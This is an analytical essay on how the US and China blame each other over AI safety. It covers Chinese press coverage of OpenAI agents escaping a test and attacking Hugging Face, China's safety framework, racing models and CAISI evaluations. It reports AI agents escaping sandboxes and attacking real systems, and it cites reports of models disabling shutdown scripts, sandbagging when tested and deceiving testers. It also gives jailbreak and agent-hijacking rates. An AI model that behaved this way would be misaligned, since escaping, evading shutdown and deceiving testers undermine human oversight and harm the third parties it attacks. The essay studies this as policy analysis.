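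The other commentary, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), appeared on 7 August, after senior US officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to finalise a voluntary framework for governing AI. According to the article, the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models from government safety testing and in practice leaves American companies free to use, adapt and distil them. The writer calls this an implicit admission that Chinese models have become too important to ignore, and says Washington treats Chinese technology as valuable in business while presenting it as dangerous in speeches.

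This criticism is effective because a government that thought the models dangerous would have good reason to test them first. But the exemption may exist because a voluntary agreement with American companies gives Washington no power over Chinese developers, and because CAISI already tests some Chinese models separately.

Most of the article is about how China can win. The writer cites as weaknesses the slow and costly development of Chinese chips and a coming shortage of good training data, and calls for a complete Chinese "innovation ecosystem". This is sensible industrial advice, but it treats AI as a contest between nations, which is what those making the Chinese case accuse Washington of doing.

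### How the Chinese press told the Hugging Face story

The break-in at Hugging Face gave Chinese critics much stronger evidence, because OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company without being told to. It also gave the Chinese press a patriotic story, since Hugging Face had used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for the investigation after American models refused to help.

On 23 July the tabloid Global Times ran an article by Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (misspelling in the original). The headline goes further than the article, which reports only that Hugging Face used the model to analyse data from the attack. The reporters took the headline's stronger wording, "rein in", from a Reuters report published the same day.

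*How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) claims more in its title than in its text. Wei Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, wrote in the South China Morning Post that the model had analysed the attack, traced abnormal behaviour and supported the emergency response, none of which amounts to stopping an attack. Xinhua wrote that Zhipu's model "saved the day", using the word *jiuchang*, a theatre term for stepping in to rescue a performance. On Weibo, state-led channels promoted the hashtag "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model" alongside one about OpenAI losing control. The cybersecurity think tank Anquan Neican concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence.

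ChinaTalk reviewed the evidence and concluded that Hugging Face's staff had mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack afterwards, rather than to stop it. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and had been able to "contain it very quickly using this model". But Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who read both OpenAI's report and the independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood, wrote that he had seen no evidence of significant real-time defence by open models.

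Jernite's remark may still be partly right, because reading the logs quickly can help a company find stolen passwords and close remaining security holes. But any sufficiently capable model that didn't refuse to read the logs could have done the same work, so this case is weak evidence that Chinese models are better at defence.

China's Ministry of State Security was more accurate than many headlines on this point. In a notice translated by Sinocism, the ministry wrote that the Chinese model had completed the "attribution analysis", the work of tracing where an attack came from. But it credited the decision to use that model, GLM-5.2, to "the testers", which would mean OpenAI, when the victim had made that decision. The ministry also wrote for effect, opening with invented lines spoken by the escaping model and warning readers that their own phones and computers might be the next target.

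Science and Technology Daily treated loss of control as an engineering problem in a Chinese-language report on the incident, published on 29 August for readers interested in science. The report drew heavily on the findings that OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published three days earlier, with Chinese translations. It asked how developers could detect in time an attack that nobody had ordered, and how they could stop groups of agents from making it worse. The passages that ChinaTalk translated don't compare the two countries' models. The newspaper's "supervillain" article a month earlier, by contrast, was in English and argued with American politicians.

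Chinese specialists were similarly practical. Huang Wenhong, the researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry, told the newspaper that defenders should treat every agent as a potential insider threat, limit its privileges and isolate it automatically when it misbehaves. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, worried most about the agents' persistence. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, he wrote, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed on the last attempt. He also wanted stricter disclosure that separates confirmed facts from speculation, a distinction that much of the coverage of GLM-5.2 did not make clearly.

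At the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, turned to AI safety as well. ChinaTalk described its article as a "bombshell op-ed" that tried to set the tone before the September summit between Trump and Xi, and asked whether state media had finally begun to take AI safety seriously. The timing makes the article notable as a diplomatic signal, though the account lacks the authority of a ministry or a *People's Daily* editorial.

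### Are open models safer?

Chinese commentators concluded from the episode that open models are safer than closed ones. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, told Global Times that the incident had exposed "structural flaws" in the American approach. He argued that the filters had shut out the defenders, whereas no company can refuse a defender who runs an open model.

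Open models also allow independent checks. Anyone can examine one for as long as they like, while the maker of a closed model decides who may test it and how. Zhang Yue, the Shandong University professor whom Xinhua quoted, said the critical question was whether people could adequately understand, verify and supervise an increasingly autonomous system. In his view, open models help by making the field more diverse.

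The incident supports the first part of this argument well, but Shrenik Kothari's proposal to give trusted users controlled access would solve the same problem without releasing any weights.

The incident doesn't show that open models are less likely to escape. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, and every developer tests its models in private before release. The agents could have escaped in the same way if OpenAI had planned to publish the weights a month later. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also bypassed a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

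Even when researchers can download a model, they often can't tell from its weights why it acted as it did. Openness helps both attackers and defenders, so one successful investigation doesn't show which side gains more.

### Export controls and the security minister's essay

Chinese officials are most direct when they accuse Washington of turning AI into a contest. The most senior official to write about this at length was Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, in an essay published on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the Chinese internet regulator's magazine. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

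Scholars say that such controls could make everyone less safe. Zhang Linghan argued that governments had stretched the idea of security so far that it damaged trust and made it harder for countries to cooperate on safety standards and risk assessment. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, said that Washington used talk of a Chinese threat to justify containment and rally allies. If the two countries' experts stop sharing what they learn, each country may repeat mistakes the other has already made.

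This is a plausible but incomplete argument against export controls, because Washington could restrict chip sales and still exchange information about accidents. American officials also argue that the controls keep dangerous abilities away from a rival military, a concern the Chinese commentaries mostly dismiss as a pretext. Cai is again more careful than the newspapers. She wants the two countries to share methods for testing models and to notify each other of accidents, but accepts that neither will soon cooperate on advanced chips or military uses.

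Chen Yixin's own essay shows that Beijing also sees a contest. He called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). Chen wrote that whoever seizes the opportunities of industries such as AI "will grasp the pulse of the times", and that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. He made innovation the "primary driving force" of policy and security its "baseline requirement". Bessent could make much of this argument for the United States.

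Chen's fears were also mostly about people misusing AI rather than AI malfunctioning. He put political stability first, warning that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. He also worried about foreign intelligence agencies collecting data, and about AI that finds and exploits flaws in computer systems. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

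Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen runs an intelligence service and wrote about the threats that such a service handles, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing ignores extreme risks. The essay is good evidence that the security ministry fears American AI, but it offers little support for the narrower claim that American companies are careless.

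### Loss of control in China's own safety framework

The day after Chen's essay, Chinese regulators published the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes loss of control as a danger of AI in general. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release, the national cybersecurity standards committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is therefore stronger evidence of Beijing's thinking than any newspaper commentary.

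*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee TC260, says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of AI development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One of its five principles is "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The security ministry used the same Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, when it wrote that OpenAI's model had lost control and fled.

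The document warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, obtain access and resources without permission, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes a model that escaped its test environment to improve its score and broke into real outside systems. This closely matches the Hugging Face incident, but the document names neither OpenAI nor the United States, and attributes the behaviour only to "individual models".

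In another passage, the framework does blame foreign governments, saying that "individual countries" maliciously use export controls to block the global AI supply chain. That complaint is about the supply of chips and software, and the framework treats export controls and escaping models as separate risks.

The document is equally balanced on openness. It says that developers of closed models set their own safety rules, that outsiders have trouble auditing those rules, and that the safeguards may misjudge a situation. It also says that users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. Chinese regulators thus accepted the main American objection to open weights while the Chinese press was praising open models.

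Beijing's warnings about losing control of AI are hard to dismiss as propaganda against American companies, partly because they began before OpenAI's embarrassment. The first edition, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, creating a risk that it would compete with humans for control. The second edition added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that the second edition showed growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

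What the framework asks of Chinese developers is less dramatic. It gives separate safety responsibilities to those who develop models, those who provide services and those who use them, with guidelines for each stage from research to daily use. An appendix covers the management of AI agents. The faults that the drafters list also indicate what they want developers to fix:

- Train safety rules into a model thoroughly enough for it to follow them.
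- Keep records of training data and make sure that it comes from lawful sources.
- Give agents only the access they need.
- Contain agents securely and monitor them as they work.

In return, the drafters offer regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes and correct them. They call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and propose nothing resembling an order to slow down.

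China's foreign ministry described the framework's measures as recommendations, but a separate policy of May 2026 requires developers of agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. It also says that users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the Beijing research group Concordia AI said would be the first in the world.

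### China's own race

According to the framework, Chinese developers are likely to face the same dangers, and Chinese companies have many of the same incentives as American ones. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Developers in such a crowded market have to compete hard for users. Science and Technology Daily itself boasted that Chinese models handle more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. If competition for market share makes American companies careless, it should do the same to Chinese ones.

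Beijing also encourages speed. In 2025 the State Council set out an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare and government, and to promote international cooperation. Cowhig reports that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by the middle of 2026. Although rapid adoption isn't the same as a race to build the most powerful model, and an assistant in a hospital may carry little risk of escape, adoption puts more agents into systems where a failure could do damage. The framework acknowledges this when it warns that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world.

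China has an approval process for public models, but the law doesn't require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese companies had reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. The other five may have tested in private, but outsiders would have to trust them, and Chinese commentators make the same complaint about closed American models.

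The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, but Chinese executives generally have not. Some prominent people in China have argued for caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview published in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first. The investor Zhang Hongjiang told Yicai Global, in *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), that developers should put more effort into testing models than into extending their capabilities. Neither man was speaking for a company competing to build the leading Chinese models.

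When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, the state-run China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Anthropic may well profit from a slowdown that leaves it ahead. But if Chinese critics attack American companies both for racing and for proposing to slow down, those companies can do little to satisfy them.

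Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, interprets Beijing's position more charitably. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's progress is the problem. That is reasonable when the proposal comes from a competitor, but it can also excuse Chinese companies from scrutiny.

The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan argues that China will act seriously on AI safety only once it sees the issue as a domestic priority, much as it did with climate policy about a decade ago. A major security incident could bring that about. Schaefer, however, suspects that Beijing would respond as it did to COVID-19, by not sharing what had happened. The Chinese case against OpenAI rests heavily on reports that OpenAI and American investigators chose to publish.

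## The case that mutual blame hides a danger both countries share

Some scholars and analysts in both countries think the argument over which country is reckless makes AI more dangerous. They believe any developer could lose control of an advanced model. In their view, a country that blames its rival will hurry to stay ahead, dismiss the rival's warnings and check its own companies less carefully. Most of them accept that the United States and China will keep competing, and some agree with particular accusations.

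Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, made the argument to American readers of TIME magazine in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* (2025). He attacked reasoning he found common in American policy and technology circles, that the United States needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. He said this reasoning gave cover for a "reckless race to the bottom".

He answered mostly with facts. He wrote that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. In the first half of 2025, China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined. This is good evidence that Beijing regulates AI, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers could control an advanced system, because Chinese rules also restrict political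 content.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a more theoretical argument in China Daily the following May. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) argues that without shared guardrails, each side's effort to secure itself through technological advantage may leave both less secure. The guardrails she means are practical arrangements such as incident reports, crisis communication and limits on high-risk uses. She would accept common formats for testing models, but not one country's test results as an international standard, nor intrusive audits of a model's weights or training data. Her conditions would protect Chinese companies from American inspectors, but Washington would have to accept a good deal without verifying it.

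Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. He made the suggestion in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The shared risks he lists include loss of control, biological misuse and terrorists' use of AI.

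Western critics have focused on the idea of a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can crowd out careful discussion and start the race it describes. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a contest for decisive supremacy went beyond the evidence. After DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote that the rational American response was international collaboration. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin said in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that it was "complete BS" that America must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down.

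These critics disagree about whether there is a race. If there isn't one, the United States can slow down and lose little. If there is, as Cai accepts, slowing down may let someone else take the lead, and advocates of caution have to explain why that would be safer.

### Two countries with the same enemy

Psychologists noticed a similar pattern of blame during the Cold War. In 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and talked to people in public places. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) he reported that their picture of the United States closely matched the American picture of the Soviet Union. People in each country said that the other side was the aggressor and couldn't be trusted, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most of those people didn't really support it, and that its policy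 verged on madness. His evidence was informal, and Soviet citizens had reasons to be careful about what they told a foreigner.

The United States and China make similar accusations about each other's AI. American officials worry about backdoors in Chinese models. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude.

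The two sides also describe their fear of the other's victory in similar terms. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* called the comparison abhorrent, but reported that Liu's post received sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese media. Liu gave this fear as one reason for staying at DeepSeek, and he joined what he called a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the models anyway. Many Americans working on AI could give the same reasons for their own work, citing Chinese developers instead.

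Even critics of the race can fall into this habit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua faults both governments in her September article. But a month earlier, in CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), she contrasted a vision of AI as a strategic asset with one of AI as a global public good, and credited China with the second. Soon afterwards, China's security minister called AI an arena for strategic rivalry.

But the similarity of the two countries' accusations doesn't make both false. The Soviet government did deceive its people, whatever Soviet citizens thought about Washington. The similarity is a reason to check both accusations, which requires evidence about the models and their developers.

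In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how such pictures can survive evidence against them. He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, so a government that expects hostility finds it in ambiguous acts. He added that people see the other side as more unified and deliberate than it is. An American who assumed Beijing had ordered the Weibo hashtags about OpenAI would be making this mistake.

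Jervis also observed that a government that knows its own intentions are defensive tends to assume its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's alarm as a sign of bad faith. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua who writes about disinformation in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks AI speeds up these errors. When trust is low, she writes, people assume the worst about anything unclear, and a convincing fake video can do damage before anyone has checked it.

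Jervis didn't think hostility is always a misunderstanding. Threats can frighten a defensive country into arming itself, but concessions can encourage an aggressive one, and it is hard to tell from outside which kind a country is. Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that with military AI, the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks the situation is worse than the usual security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect what it has, because both countries also hope to use AI to gain an advantage. If Qi is right, better communication would remove only some of the suspicion.

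### Warnings that sound like tactics

Blame makes it harder for one country to believe the other's warnings. In an essay of 12 September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei asked the leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models, but he also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation by Chinese companies. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

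Global Times followed up with an investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which claimed to find an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. It noted that the American companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. That objection would be fair even if nobody had mentioned China.

China Daily similarly described the call and other American chief executives' support for it as "a coordinated play". Although the newspaper blamed the Americans, it also accepted much of the case against mutual blame. Its article warned that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder to cooperate on the risks, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported.

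Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of Global Times, believed part of the warning. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn a slowdown at the AI frontier into a cage for China's AI development"), Hu (2026) accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the risk and agreed that loss of control was an urgent problem in American laboratories. But he concluded from the proposed export controls that Amodei also wanted to hold China back. Hu argued that AI is still subject to geopolitics, so Chinese readers should ask how Washington might use a slowdown.

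Sun Chenghao made the same objection more calmly to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Its report on China's response to the slowdown debate, *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, quotes him as saying that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they delayed Chinese progress. He said the room to cooperate shrinks if every discussion of safety turns to relative advantage and restrictions. He suggested starting with a few risks that neither country wants and that both can verify.

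Some analysts in Washington feel the same distrust and regard Beijing's statements about safety as a performance. In each country, people can dismiss a true warning because the speaker would gain from it.

Chinese readers take some American writing about AI risk seriously. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reported in May that Western essays on AI safety were surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January, an influential WeChat account summarized it faithfully and respectfully the next day, even though the essay wasn't friendly to Beijing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an American response to the essay, argued that great-power rivalry becomes "suicidally reckless" if the technology is as dangerous as Amodei says.

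So accusations alone probably don't explain the colder reception in September. By then Amodei had a specific plan that competitors had endorsed within hours, and a summit between Trump and Xi was less than two weeks away. A warning seems to lose credibility fastest when it comes with a proposal that burdens only the other country.

### Easier questions at home

Blaming a rival can also protect companies from scrutiny by their own government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. In the advertisement, Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global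 dominance. If Andreessen is right, a rule that slows American companies is a danger. Both men also had money in the industry such rules would restrain.

Amodei, who wants stronger safety measures, accepted part of this reasoning. He told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue against American legislation on the grounds that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. It is hard to know how much this argument has changed policy, because the Trump administration also disliked regulation for other reasons and might have rejected new rules even if China had no AI industry.

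Hu's article provides a Chinese example, since he placed the danger in American laboratories while his own friends in Beijing were taking precautions against the same kind of risk. He wrote that almost all his Chinese acquaintances who used OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, installed it on a separate computer so that it couldn't steal their passwords or do something unexpected. He then wrote that such risks were really happening inside Anthropic's and OpenAI's laboratories.

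Hu also called the idea that Chinese open models might be harder to control than American closed ones, because users can alter them, "pure nonsense." The official safety framework published the same day was less dismissive of the dangers of open models, but Beijing has a reason to prefer Hu's position in public. Kendra Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that open weights have become a geopolitical position for China, and about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

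### Winning as the safety policy

The most direct effect of blame is to make winning look like a country's safest option. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed a similar view when he ranked a Chinese lead above safety problems as a concern. Amodei made a more careful argument, telling ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe.

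Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model has four main parts:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill, a random number between zero and an upper limit *μ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the team's choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions.
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow it down. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.
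- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*.

With enmity at 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. A team with enmity at 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster and will accept a lot of risk to keep the rival from winning.

The arithmetic is simplest for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety level at *μ*/(2*e*), where *e* is enmity, or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose *μ* is 1. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.8, safety falls to 0.625 and the risk is 37.5 percent. At an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent.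 The risk rises only because the teams dislike losing more, since their skill and their awareness of the danger stay the same.

A larger *μ* reduces the risk, because cutting corners then matters less, relative to skill, in deciding who wins. The three researchers also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety.

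In the model, the value a team places on a rival's win is (1 − *e*) times the rival's safety level, where *e* is enmity. Calling the other government tyrannical gives people a reason for more enmity, and calling the other country's developers careless lowers the safety level people expect from them. Either accusation can therefore reduce the value of a rival's win, which gives a team another reason to try to win the race.

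### An illustration with numbers

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows how believing that its rival is careless can reverse a country's decision. Suppose a country that slows down has a 40 percent chance of leading in AI and, if it leads, a 2 percent risk of a catastrophic accident. If it races, its chance of leading rises to 70 percent, but its accident risk if it leads rises to 10 percent. If it doesn't lead, its rival does.

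If the country believes that the rival's accident risk is 10 percent, the total risk from slowing down is 40 percent of 2 percent plus 60 percent of 10 percent, which comes to 6.8 percent. The total risk from racing is 10 percent. The choice changes as the rival looks more dangerous:

| Accident risk the country expects if the rival leads | Total risk if it slows down | Total risk if it races |
|---|---|---|
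| 10% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 20.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 40% | 24.8% | 19% |

Racing looks safer above about 20.7 percent. A government that believed its own officials' warnings about the rival could reach that conclusion even if it had no interest in profit or dominance.

But the rival can do the same calculation. Suppose each country puts the other's accident risk at 40 percent, so both race. The real risk is then 10 percent whoever leads, compared with 2 percent if both had slowed down. Both countries raced to make the world safer, but they made it more dangerous because each overestimated the other's risk by a factor of four.

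The example depends heavily on how much of its lead a country gives up by slowing down. If caution reduced its chance of leading only from 70 to 65 percent, slowing down would be safer however careless the rival was. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues for something like this, on the grounds that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, which gives it a lead of one or two years. Hu, who admits he is no AI expert, puts the gap between the countries' models at three to six months. If he is closer to the truth, America could lose much more of its lead by slowing down.

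Amodei would change the numbers another way, by using export controls to build a lead large enough that the leader could give up some of it to work on safety. Anthropic likewise argues that a commanding lead for democracies by 2028 would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument is still a serious objection to the critics of mutual blame. If controls gave a country a 65 percent chance of leading even when it slowed down, and the rival's accident risk stayed at 10 percent, total risk would fall from 6.8 to 4.8 percent.

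The controls would work only if the rival didn't respond by taking more risks. If they frightened the rival into racing so hard that its accident risk rose to 40 percent, total risk for the slower country would be 15.3 percent, more than twice what it was without the controls. Washington would also have to use any lead it gained to improve safety, but Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down.

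### Why a frightened country might help its rival

The same numbers also give a country that fears its rival's carelessness a reason to help, and the more careless it thinks the rival is, the more it stands to gain. Suppose a country expects its rival's accident risk to be 40 percent, but could reduce that to 10 percent by sharing methods for testing and controlling AI. If the country slows down, sharing cuts its total risk from 24.8 to 6.8 percent. Even if it races, sharing cuts its risk from 19 to 10 percent.

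This is the strongest reply to people who think that a reckless rival rules out cooperation. It doesn't require either government to trust the other or to stop competing. Sharing might also help the rival's developers build better AI, but in this example that would add little risk. If the rival's chance of being ahead of the slower country rose from 60 to 70 percent, total risk would still be only 7.6 percent.

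The Cold War offers a partial precedent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. Dong points out that the hotline settled none of their fundamental disputes, but in later crises it gave leaders a few hours when they might otherwise have acted too quickly.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that engagement on AI could make systems safer in both countries and show each government what precautions the other takes, which might ease the pressure to race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowledge of how powerful the systems are raises the danger, but a country can describe how it tests its systems without revealing their power. Learning about the other country's precautions would only be reassuring if those precautions were good.

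The illustration also covers only accidents. Many American officials fear what the Communist Party would do with a powerful AI that works perfectly, and Chinese officials have the same fear about the American military. Sharing safety methods does not ease that fear, because a method that keeps an AI under its operators' control would also make it more useful to the rival government.

Talks can also fail because governments want different things from them. According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis, the American side brought technical experts to the two countries' first official meeting on AI, in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted looser export controls. For 2026, the analysis recommended refusing any exchange of chips for safety promises. A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review agreed that existential risks shouldn't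 be used for bargaining. It called for each side to learn enough about the other to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration".

Xiao suggests starting with shared methods for evaluating models and designated contacts for AI emergencies. A government that believed its own warnings about the other country would have good reason to take these modest steps.

### When the accusation is true

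Critics of blame can go too far, because an accurate accusation gives a country information it needs. In the illustration, being too trusting is worse than being too suspicious. A country that mistakes a rival's 40 percent accident risk for 10 percent will slow down when racing would have been safer, which adds 5.8 points to its total risk. Racing because it mistakes a 10 percent risk for 40 percent adds only 3.2 points.

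The China Media Project makes a version of this argument against optimistic accounts of Chinese regulation. It asks why a country so intent on regulating AI trails the United States in protecting its models against misuse, and it names Concordia AI among the groups that amplify Beijing's promises. This is a reasonable challenge to Tse's article, because the number of new standards doesn't explain this gap.

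An accusation can also make the accused country's AI safer, as the recovery in some Chinese models' refusal rates suggests. Before the recovery, public benchmarks had shown which models had a specific fault, so engineers knew what to fix. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins doesn't identify any fault they could fix.

Cai's position allows this kind of criticism. She objects to one country turning its own test results into rules for everyone. But she also proposes that experts compare their testing methods, and those experts would sometimes have to admit that one side's models were worse.

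## What US government tests of Chinese models measured

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, work the AI Action Plan had asked for. It published one of them jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The evaluations supply many of the figures in the American case against Chinese developers, and they support some of its charges much better than others.

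CAISI ran different combinations of capability, safeguard and hijacking tests on different models, so the results don't form a single series.

| Published | Model | What the testers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, Party narratives | Behind American models on almost everything |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship | Best Chinese model so far, heavily censored in Chinese |
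| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind, often cheaper |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Mixed |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability, with a finding on safeguards | Far behind American models, but willing to attack |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | Best open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind |

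### DeepSeek in September 2025

In the first and broadest evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

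In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. NIST's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. The ratio is consistent with rates of 1 and 12 percent or 8 and 96 percent, which a company choosing a model would weigh very differently.

When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

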